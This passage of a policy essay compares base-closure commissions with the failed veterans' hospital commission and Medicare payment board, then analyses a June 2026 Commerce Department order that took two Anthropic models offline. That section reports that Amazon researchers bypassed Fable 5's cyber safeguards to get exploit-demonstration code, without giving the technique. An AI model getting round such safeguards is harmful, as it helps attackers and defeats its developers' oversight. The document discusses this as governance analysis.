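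Communities also lobbied the commission directly. Mayer reports that local governments and groups in southern California spent close to $1 million lobbying it in 1995. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 of that trying unsuccessfully to save the shipyard, and San Diego budgeted $200,000 to keep its bases off the list. Towns evidently thought they could influence the commission, but the spending does not show that they did. Some lobbying may have improved the commission's decisions, for example when communities found errors in the cost estimates.

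### Three refusals

The Pentagon began asking for more rounds in 1997. The Congressional Research Service records what happened to the proposals in the Senate, where they faced less opposition than in the House.

| Year | Rounds proposed | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1999 and 2001 | The Armed Services Committee tied 9 to 9. The full Senate voted 66 to 33 to wait until the Pentagon could measure costs and savings more accurately |
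| 1998 | 2001 and 2005 | The committee rejected a 2001 round by 10 to 8 |
| 1999 | 2001 and 2003 | The full Senate voted 60 to 40 against |

The quarrel over the Kelly and McClellan depots continued. Hansen chaired the Depot Caucus, a group of about 50 lawmakers with depots, shipyards or laboratories to protect. In 1997 its House members passed a ban on private depot work at the two sites until the three surviving depots reached 80 percent of capacity. The four senators from California and Texas threatened to block the defence bill, and Congress eventually let contractors compete with the government depots for the work.

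In April 1998, the acting air force secretary, Whitten Peters, wrote a memo about the competition for McClellan's work, describing White House interest in getting the aerospace company Lockheed Martin to bid and keep the jobs in Sacramento. When the memo leaked, Representative Norman Sisisky told Peters that it had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new rounds. Lockheed Martin bid and lost to a team made up of Boeing and the surviving depot in Utah, but the suspicion that the White House had favoured the company had already damaged trust.

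### Interference or falling need

Mayer attributes the refusal partly to bitterness over 1995, but he also offers two other explanations. One is that the commissions had used up the easy closures. Defense Secretary William Perry had said as much in January 1995, months before Clinton's intervention. The closures that remained were more painful politically. The other is that the deficits of the 1980s had given way to a forecast surplus and the defence budget was growing again, so the savings mattered less.

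The military still wanted to close bases. In 1995 the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission had agreed with the Pentagon that surplus bases would remain after that year's round. In 1998 the Pentagon put the surplus at 23 percent, or about 60 of the 259 major bases left. It reached this figure by comparing cuts in bases with cuts in forces since 1989, which assumes that bases and forces matched in 1989. Glass (1996), in *Closing Military Bases*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, warned that no clear formula links the size of the forces to the number of bases they need. The closures would shrink the base structure by 21 percent, which was less than the fall of more than 35 percent in defence spending since 1985 but more than the 14 percent fall in spending on operations and maintenance.

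Members also had reason to doubt the savings. The Pentagon had expected the first round to save about $850 million by 1995, after costs, but by 1996 it estimated a net cost of about $500 million. It had counted on $2.4 billion from selling land but received about $74 million. The Congressional Budget Office still expected large savings in the long run, but said nobody could measure them precisely, because they consist of money the Pentagon would have spent if the bases had stayed open.

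The 1999 proposal is the best test of whether Clinton's interference was decisive. Its sponsors, Senators John McCain and Carl Levin, scheduled the first round late enough for the next president to nominate the commission, and they banned privatisation in place unless the commission recommended it. If senators had objected only to Clinton's interference, these changes should have won many of them over. But the proposal got 40 votes, seven more than McCain and Levin's side had in 1997.

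Clinton's interference may well have decided the tied committee vote of 1997, but it probably did not decide the votes in the full Senate, where the margins were much larger. It also gave members who feared for their own bases a respectable reason to vote no. Some of them had more to fear because he had kept work at Kelly and McClellan, which left the depots in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia half empty and made them obvious candidates for the next list.

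### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | 1995 round | Requests of 1997 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Met | Partly met: most members accepted that there were surplus bases, but many doubted the savings or saw no urgency |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Met | Met |
| Losers not known in advance | Met: Congress had authorised the round five years before the list | Partly met: the half-empty depots were likely targets |
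| Trusted fact-finders | Met | Partly met: members doubted the Pentagon's savings figures and feared that the White House would interfere again |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Met | Met |
| Time to deliberate | Met | Met |

The 1995 round hurt the commission's reputation less than the administration's, since Clinton's critics were defending the commission's decision against him. In December 2001, after he had left office, Congress authorised a 2005 round that included a similar ban on privatisation in place. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress has authorised none since.

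## Two later uses of the model: veterans' hospitals and Medicare payments

Congress has twice written versions of the base-closure procedure into law for health care, but neither of the bodies it created ever had any members. In 2010 it created a board to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In 2018 it created a commission to reorganise the government's hospitals for veterans.

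Closing a veterans' hospital hurts one area, as closing a base does, but Congress had never firmly agreed that hospitals should close. Most members did want Medicare's costs to grow more slowly, but the cuts would have affected a national industry with doctors and insurers in every district.

### Why Congress tried the procedure on veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides care for about nine million enrolled veterans. Its *VA Recommendations to the Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission* (2022) puts the median age of VA facilities at nearly 60 years, compared with 8.5 years for private hospitals. Many VA facilities were built when most treatment required a hospital stay. The department expected demand for outpatient care to grow by nearly 50 percent by 2029, and demand for inpatient medical and surgical care to fall in 13 of its 18 regions.

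The Department of Veterans Affairs had tried to reorganise once before, without a binding procedure. In 2003 its health chief proposed closing seven facilities, building two large ones and opening 48 clinics. An independent commission held 38 hearings on the plan and visited 81 sites, and the secretary, Anthony Principi, announced a final version in 2004. In a later account quoted by Hatch (2021) in *Veterans Affairs Asset and Infrastructure Review Act*, Principi said that Congress did not have to accept or reject the plan as a whole, so some of the new hospitals and clinics went ahead while most of the closures and other changes to existing facilities did not.

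U.S. Congress' *VA MISSION Act of 2018* (2018) was supposed to solve that problem. Its procedure closely follows the 1990 base-closure law, including a list that must be accepted or rejected as a whole and that takes effect unless Congress disapproves it.

| Step | Deadline in the law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The president nominates nine commissioners | May 31, 2021 | President Biden nominated eight in March 2022 |
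| The department publishes its list | January 31, 2022 | It did so on March 14, 2022 |
| The commission holds hearings and sends its own list to the president | January 31, 2023 | There was no commission |
| The president approves the whole list, or the process ends | March 30, 2023 | Not reached |
| Congress may enact a resolution of disapproval | 45 days after the president sends the list | Not reached |
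| The department starts work | Three years after the president sends the list | Not reached |

The commission could change the department's list only where the list departed substantially from published criteria. Before recommending closures, it had to hold hearings in the affected regions and hear from a veteran and a local elected official. Up to two-thirds of the commission's personnel and half its analysts could be on loan from the department, whereas the 1990 law limited those shares to a third and a fifth for the base-closure commissions.

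### Agreement to modernise but not to close

Both parties and the main veterans' organisations supported the law, but they had agreed to modernise the hospitals, which can mean building as well as closing. Denis McDonough, the secretary in 2022, said that the review differed from base closures because it would shift the department's footprint rather than shrink it, according to U.S. Medicine's *AIR Report Alarms Legislators Where Shutdowns Might Occur*. Government Executive's *The VA Proposes Closing a Dozen Hospitals* (2022) reported that the total number of sites would grow by about 6 percent under his plan.

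Hatch identifies a deeper difference in whom each process serves. Base closures serve the government's own need to run the military efficiently. The hospital plan had to serve the needs and preferences of veterans, who could object that it served neither. The military can also order its people to a new base, but a hospital that moves may lose its nurses.

Some critics thought the commission's true purpose was to push veterans into private care, which another part of the same law had made easier to use at public expense. The Military Officers Association of America helped draft the law, and MOAA's *What Does the VA Facility Realignment Plan Mean for Veterans' Health Care?* says veterans' groups had this worry at the time. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents most of the department's staff, said the law was designed to privatise large parts of the system. AFGE's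 *Save My VA Talking Points* (2022) also attacked the procedure because it "slashes the power of Senators and Representatives to fight against proposed closures". Members of Congress had given up that power over bases because they thought some had to close, but people who don't think any hospital should close have a reason to oppose a commission that takes it away.

### The list of March 2022

The department made 1,433 recommendations, 540 about buildings and the rest about services. *VA Health Care* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, sorted the 540 by type.

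| Facility | Close | Replace | Update | Open new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical centres | 16 | 23 | 80 | 13 |
| Outpatient clinics | 139 | 112 | 2 | 112 |
| Separate nursing and rehabilitation centres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Total | 157 | 136 | 83 | 164 |

The country would have ended up with only three fewer medical centres, but some places would have lost theirs, including Chillicothe in Ohio, Hot Springs in South Dakota and Castle Point in New York. Rural areas would have fared worse than cities, with closures making up 60 percent of the changes to existing rural facilities and 35 percent of those to urban ones.

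The gains were also more local than the savings from closing bases, which every district shares. The department called its hospital plan a massive investment, and most of the benefit would have gone to places that got new buildings. It calculated that nearly 150,000 more veterans would live within 30 minutes of primary care, which is less than 2 percent of those enrolled. A senator whose state lost a hospital could point to little that the state got in return.

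The department's evidence had gaps too. The department was relying on private doctors to treat some of the veterans whose hospitals would close, but GAO found that the department had no data on how long those doctors' patients waited for appointments. It had also restricted information sharing while it drew up the list. A commission might have caught such problems at its hearings, as the 1995 base-closure commission caught errors in the Pentagon's cost estimates.

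### How twelve senators stopped the commission

On June 27, 2022, twelve senators announced that the process "does not have our support and will not move forward." One of them was Jon Tester of Montana, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the nominations. In March he had welcomed a group of appointments that included the eight commissioners, according to the committee's *Tester Statement on President Biden's Picks to Fill Critical Positions*. The committee held no confirmation hearings after the announcement, and the commission could not legally start work without confirmed members.

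The signatures on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Tester, Manchin, Rounds, Colleagues Statement on Bipartisan Opposition* suggest that local interests mattered more than party. Seven Democrats and five Republicans signed, including both senators from Montana, New Mexico, Ohio, South Dakota and West Virginia. Of the seven states represented, only Ohio and South Dakota appear in Government Executive's account of hospitals that would close without a direct replacement. Smaller losses could evidently be enough to prompt opposition. In *Heinrich, Luján Announce Halt of Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission Process*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, New Mexico's senators told voters that the state's clinics were no longer in jeopardy.

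Twelve senators stopped the process without a vote. If the commission had produced a list that the president approved, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of both houses to block it, as with base closures.

Representative Mike Bost of Illinois, the senior Republican on the House veterans' committee, said he was astonished that senators were refusing a responsibility the law gave them. The opponents replied that the department could modernise without the commission, according to Army Times' *VA's hospital closure commission won't move ahead* (2022). The department must still review its property needs every four years, but those reviews do not produce a list that would take effect if Congress did not block it.

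Biden's delay had made the senators' task easier. The law called for nominations eight months before the department's list, so that senators could consider the commissioners without knowing which hospitals were at risk. Robert Wilkie, a former veterans' secretary, was already complaining about the missing nominations in September 2021, in Wilkie and Bartels (2021), *Veterans Affairs Infrastructure Desperately Needs Review*. When the names came, the list followed within about a week, so a vote on the commissioners had become a vote on the closures.

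Prompt nominations might not have saved the commission, however. In March 2019, senators from both parties introduced a bill to abolish it (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019), almost three years before any list appeared.

### The Medicare board and its trigger

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The president was to appoint its 15 full-time members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. In Brookings' *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011), the economist Henry Aaron praised Congress for creating the board and compared it to the Federal Reserve, which Congress set up because it knew it would be tempted to use monetary policy for political ends.

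The board could propose cuts only if Medicare spending per patient was growing faster than a target. Every year Medicare's chief actuary compared the target with average growth over five years, made up of the two previous years, the current year and forecasts for the next two. Until 2017 the target was the average of general inflation and medical inflation over the same five years. From 2018 it was the growth of the economy per person plus one percentage point.

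The yearly figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) show how close the board came to having to act. In the 2016 figures, the five-year averages were 1.60 percent for general inflation and 3.08 percent for medical inflation, so the target was their midpoint, 2.34 percent.

| Year of decision | Average growth in spending per patient | Target | Result |
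|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.22% | 2.34% | No cuts, by 0.12 points |
| 2017 | 2.16% | 2.88% | No cuts, by 0.72 points |

The actuary found every year from 2013 that spending was growing more slowly than the target. The 2017 forecast was that growth would first exceed the target in 2021. According to KFF's *FAQs*, a guide from a health policy organisation, the board would then have sent its proposal to Congress and the president in January 2022, for cuts in 2023.

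### What the board could cut

Once the board made a proposal, the health secretary had to put it into effect on August 15 unless Congress passed a law to replace it. Congress could reject a base-closure list and close nothing, but it wrote the health law to make itself find equal savings elsewhere. Members could amend the proposal only if the result saved at least as much, and the Senate needed 60 votes to waive that rule. Congress also gave itself one chance, in 2017, to end the automatic process through a special resolution.

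These restrictions on Congress were weaker than they looked, because each house can change its own rules of debate even when they appear in a statute. In 2013, 2015 and 2017 the House voted on its opening day to switch off the special rules for the board. This freed the House to consider replacements that saved less, but a proposal would still take effect automatically unless a new law stopped it.

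Congress had also forbidden the board to propose most of the savings that patients would notice. The board could not ration care, raise taxes or premiums, make patients pay more for treatment, restrict benefits or change who qualified. It also could not cut payments to providers who already faced certain other cuts under the health law. That protected hospitals and hospices until 2020, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists complained in *Final Government Funding Bill Includes Several ASA Priorities* (2018) that doctors would therefore bear a disproportionate share of the cuts. Private Medicare plans and drug plans were the other obvious targets.

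The expected savings were small. Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the board would save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, when Medicare would spend $3.9 trillion. That is 0.4 percent of that spending, or about $60 a year for each patient.

### Opponents and repeal

*Failure to Launch* (Cost and Herzberg, 2017) reports that the American Medical Association and more than 500 other organisations signed a letter calling for the board's repeal. The American Hospital Association also wanted repeal, even though its members were temporarily exempt. AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, did not ask for repeal but had never supported the board. It cared most about keeping the ban on cuts to benefits. By December 2017, more than 650 organisations had signed another letter against the board.

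The House voted 244 to 154 for repeal in June 2015 (The Washington Times, 2015). Obama had threatened a veto, and the majority was short of the two-thirds needed to override one. Only 11 Democrats voted for the bill, although ProPublica's *H.R.1190* lists 20 as cosponsors. In November 2017, with Obama out of office, the House again voted for repeal, 307 to 111. Republicans held about 240 seats, so more than 60 Democrats must have voted with them.

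Congress put the repeal into a budget deal that President Trump signed on February 9, 2018. The board had existed in law for almost eight years, and no president had nominated anyone to it.

### Why the Medicare board failed

Cost and Herzberg report that the health industry spent $500 million on lobbying in 2016 and another $100 million on congressional elections. This spending doesn't show that the industry was responsible for the board's end, because the money covered everything the industry wanted from Congress and the board had other problems.

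One reason was that spending never reached the trigger. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the reason nobody had been nominated to the board. It can only be part of the explanation, because the law also required the board to publish annual reports and make recommendations every two years on national health spending, whether or not Medicare exceeded its target. Obama still left the board empty, and in 2014 his administration agreed to cut its funding by two-thirds. Because spending stayed below the trigger, supporters had no immediate savings to defend, and nobody knows whether Congress would have accepted a proposal from the board.

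The fight over the rest of the health law also hurt the board. Republicans called it a "death panel" that would deny care to older people, although the law barred it from rationing. Cost and Herzberg add that Republicans also had a substantive reason to object. Many wanted to give older people a fixed sum to buy private insurance. The board could not consider that plan because it could only adjust payments within the existing system, and by controlling costs it would have made the plan seem less necessary.

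An earlier attempt to limit Medicare spending helps separate these causes. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut doctors' fees when spending grew faster than the economy. In 2002 the formula cut them by 4.8 percent. Doctors protested, as did patients who feared losing their doctors, so Congress restored the money and kept overriding later cuts. By 2010 the postponed cuts had grown to more than 20 percent, and in 2015 Congress abolished the formula. The quarrel over Obama's law cannot explain the overrides, because they began years before the Affordable Care Act. Nor can an unmet trigger, because spending had exceeded the limit. The case suggests that cuts affecting doctors everywhere are hard to sustain, but because patients objected too, it does not show that industry power alone was enough.

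Cost and Herzberg think the geography of the losses was decisive. A base-closure list hurts a minority of districts, so the majority can let it pass. Cuts to doctors' fees create losers in every district, so a commission does not remove members' reason for avoiding them. The votes of 2017 and 2018 fit this view, since many Democrats who did not object to the rest of the health law still voted to abolish the board. The same spending deals repealed or delayed other measures meant to pay for the law or control costs. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed* quotes one of the law's drafters, who said the opponents were groups facing the "sharp end" of those measures.

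Experts might also have struggled to win trust for their choices. Supporters hoped that the board could cut waste without harming anyone's care, but doctors and patients disagree about which treatments are wasteful. In 2009 an expert panel advised against routine breast-cancer screening before age 50, and the reaction was so strong that the health secretary assured the public that the panel did not set federal policy. Such disagreement is rare when the question is which of two shipyards has more spare capacity.

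### How empty seats can defeat a commission

Once a list reaches Congress, delay favours closures because the list takes effect unless Congress disapproves it. Before then, delay helps opponents. A president can fail to nominate commissioners, or a Senate committee can decline to hold hearings, without anyone having to vote against the commission's purpose. The veterans' law also set an expiry date of December 31, 2023, so opponents only had to delay until then.

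The 1990 base-closure law had the same weakness, since it also required Senate consent for commissioners, yet three commissions took office under it. Senators could have tried to keep the seats empty but had less reason to, because most of them wanted some bases to close. Opponents stopped the veterans' commission by keeping its seats empty, and they wanted to stop it partly because there was no similar agreement about closing hospitals.

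The Medicare law had a safeguard that the veterans' law lacked. If the board failed to make a required proposal, even because it had no members, the health secretary had to make one instead. Leaving the seats empty would not have prevented cuts, so opponents still needed to repeal the law. In the letter of December 2017, they objected that the safeguard put too much power in one person's hands, with no process for reviewing the decisions, according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018). Congress had created the base-closure commissions partly to avoid giving a cabinet secretary that kind of power. The safeguard also would work only if the secretary was willing to use it, and Tom Price, Trump's first health secretary, strongly opposed the board's whole approach.

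An AI commission would be especially vulnerable to vacancies if it existed only to respond to emergencies. Years might pass without an emergency, as they did without a Medicare trigger, and a president would have little reason to nominate members. When a dangerous model appeared, the commission might have nobody to judge the evidence. Giving a cabinet secretary backup power would fill that gap but bring back the risk of executive targeting. It would be safer to choose the members around the time of the enabling vote, as happened with most of the first base-closure commissioners in 1988, and to let them serve until their successors take office.

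### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | Veterans' hospital commission | Medicare board |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Not met: supporters agreed to modernise, but not that hospitals should close | Partly met: most members wanted slower growth in costs, but the parties disagreed about how Medicare should work |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Partly met: the losses were local, but so were many of the gains, and a national union opposed the plan | Not met: the cuts would have affected doctors and insurers in every district |
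| Losers not known in advance | Partly met: unknown in 2018, but public when the Senate had to confirm the commissioners | Partly met: nobody knew the exact cuts, but the exemptions pointed to doctors and private plans |
| Trusted fact-finders | Not met: no commissioner took office, and the department's data had gaps | Not met: no member took office, and many Republicans saw the board as partisan |
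| Narrow and comparable choices | Partly met: one hospital system, but 1,433 recommendations on buildings and services | Partly met: one programme and a numerical target, but no agreed measure of wasteful care |
| Time to deliberate | Met | Met |

Several conditions were weak in both cases, so neither shows the effect of any single one. The veterans' commission is more comparable to base closures because its procedure was nearly the same and its losses fell on particular places. Its failure is good evidence that an all-or-nothing list cannot make up for the lack of an agreed goal, though earlier nominations might have given the commission a better chance.

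Both bodies had plenty of time, which also gave opponents years to organise. The department's list came almost four years after the veterans' law, and the Medicare board produced no list in nearly eight years. A long wait does not always lead to failure, since the 1995 base closures came more than four years after Congress authorised them, but by then the procedure had already worked three times.

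## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models about a day after the government received a warning about one of them. The veterans' commission and the Medicare board, by contrast, had years to act and never did. The department used export-control law, consulted no independent panel and gave Anthropic no written reasons. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, so the order is the best available example of an AI emergency measure taken without a commission.

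### From warning to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

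Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of these safeguards and notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

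Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. People close to Anthropic said the company heard nothing of a national security threat until 1 p.m., when officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

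| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| June 13 | David Sacks, a White House adviser, says Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
| June 14 | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| June 16 | The talks end with the controls still in place |
| June 18 | Four House members from both parties send Lutnick 12 questions |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
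| June 26 | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The department lifted the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

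### How an export rule became a recall

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls what American companies may send abroad. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for a particular kind of transaction. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

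The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties for not complying. The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

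Officials had first demanded that Anthropic take the models down. Export law covers only foreign countries and foreign people, so the letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. They lost access anyway because the company could not tell them from foreign users.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Using that rule against foreigners from every country, including allies, was unusual.

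It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not count. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the department's likely argument "a considerable stretch".

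Anthropic had few ways to challenge the letter. The export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual laws on public rulemaking and court review (govinfo). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that it did not need other departments' formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). A company could still argue in court that the department had exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion's case ended after access returned.

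Towns fighting base closures also got little help from the courts, but they first had months of hearings and review, whereas Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls.

### What the two sides said about the danger

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too, without anyone having to bypass a safeguard.

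Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case in which the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including two from OpenAI, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

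Sacks described a much more serious problem. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted reluctantly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the product ahead of safety. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds a press report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The report did not explain the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

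The two sides may have been comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the technique had produced with what other models could produce. Officials seem to have been more concerned with the underlying model, since one told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. If someone can bypass Fable 5's safeguards for a harmless task, others may find a way to do so for a harmful one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a technique that defeats such safeguards broadly, but it argued that no company could release a new frontier model if every narrow bypass justified a recall.

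The bypass also doesn't explain well why the government restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was never open to the public. Officials had other reasons to worry about who was using it. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

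Kessler told the House committee that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to justify the order by weak safeguards alone, though a separate worry about Mythos 5 could still have supported part of it.

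Anthropic strengthened the safeguards before the controls ended. It says a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The administration had already punished Anthropic once that year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Anthropic, the first American company to receive that label, challenged it in court.

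This history makes it reasonable to worry that the executive branch was targeting Anthropic, but it does not prove that motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who did not sign the June order, celebrated it as vindication for throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The department also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it simply wanted to hurt the company.

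The government's treatment of OpenAI is mixed evidence on whether it singled out Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. But that request came before OpenAI's launch, and Anthropic got an order three days after it had launched. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

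Proof that the danger was real would not show why the government acted, because an official can choose a defensible target for a bad reason, as with Weinberger's list of bases. Whether the government had tested rival models in the same way, and what it did with the results, would reveal more about its motive. The four House members asked Lutnick about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

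An AI company may have more to fear from being targeted than a member of Congress with a military base in their district. Once the Pentagon has closed the base, it can no longer use it to pressure the member. The Commerce Department, however, can reimpose its controls on Anthropic, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". Under an executive order of June 2, companies may volunteer their models for government testing before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools against those that don't follow that process. A company in that position has good reason to agree to whatever officials ask and to avoid criticising them.

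### What a commission could have added

A commission would have had to publish its reasons. House members had to ask what evidence the department had, who had evaluated that evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. A base-closure commission answers most of these questions in its report. The department settled the last one in private talks with Anthropic, the only company affected.

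A commission could also have treated companies more equally by trying the same technique on several models. Anthropic did this itself, but it had an obvious interest in the result. The 1995 base-closure commission had staff who could check such evidence, but nobody had that role in June. A public test might have led to a milder order, such as one that required a better filter but kept Fable 5 available.

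The commissioners would have needed a standard for judging what they found. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Bypasses would be scored on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. These criteria resemble the published ones for base closures, except that the companies are writing the rules for judging their own products. Congress could have rejected the Pentagon's criteria, and it would need a similar power over these.

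Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic responded to the order by asking for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills introduced since then would create a statutory shutdown power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, and Sacks had earlier accused it of using fear to shape regulation in its favour, but its argument for equal treatment does not depend on its motives.

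### What waiting could have cost

The controls lasted 18 days. In a base-closure round, the commission spends about four months on the list, and Congress then has 45 days to review it. If that timetable had started on June 12 and the models had stayed online, the review period would have ended in late November. Attackers could have used Fable 5 for more than five months if the danger had been real. Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos largely because he feared attacks on the financial system.

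Shutting the models down also did harm. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival as a business. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, so the order weakened some of the defences it was supposed to protect.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to shut a model down before reviewing the evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *D* the daily harm if it is, and *C* the daily cost of a shutdown. During a review of *T* days:

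- leaving the model on costs *p* × *D* × *T* on average
- switching it off costs *C* × *T*

Switching the model off first is better when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. If a real danger would do 50 times as much harm each day as a shutdown, officials should switch the model off whenever they think the chance that the danger is real is above 2 percent. The length of the review does not affect that choice, but a longer review makes either mistake more harmful. Officials who want to punish a company can exaggerate *p* or *D*, however, and nobody can check their estimates if the evidence stays secret.

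The government's case for speed is therefore strong, and the "is informed" letter let it act without months of rulemaking. There is also a case for some secrecy, because publishing a working technique before the company has fixed the problem would help attackers, and explaining a suspicion about foreign users might reveal how intelligence agencies formed it. But commissioners with security clearances could see such evidence, and the House members had offered to hold a classified meeting. There was also little reason to hide the technique from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report.

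Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent agency that would examine an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days, after independent experts had checked the finding. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would have tested each model before its release.

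If Jassy's warning had triggered Rasser's procedure on June 11, the review could have lasted until June 14, two days after Anthropic shut the models off. A written decision might not have come until mid-July, about two weeks after the controls actually ended. The procedure might therefore have been slower both to restrict the models and to settle the case. Its main advantages would have been a milder order, if the evidence supported one, and a public record of the reasons. The agency would also need the power to order a stop before its review if a danger could not wait three days.

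### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Partly met: Anthropic and the government both accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release, but disagreed about these two |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Partly met: the order named one company, but its customers around the world lost access |
| Losers not known in advance | Not met: officials knew which company they were restricting |
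| Trusted fact-finders | Not met: the department published no evaluation, and the main public tests came from Anthropic |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Partly met: testers could try one technique on several models, but had no agreed scale for the danger |
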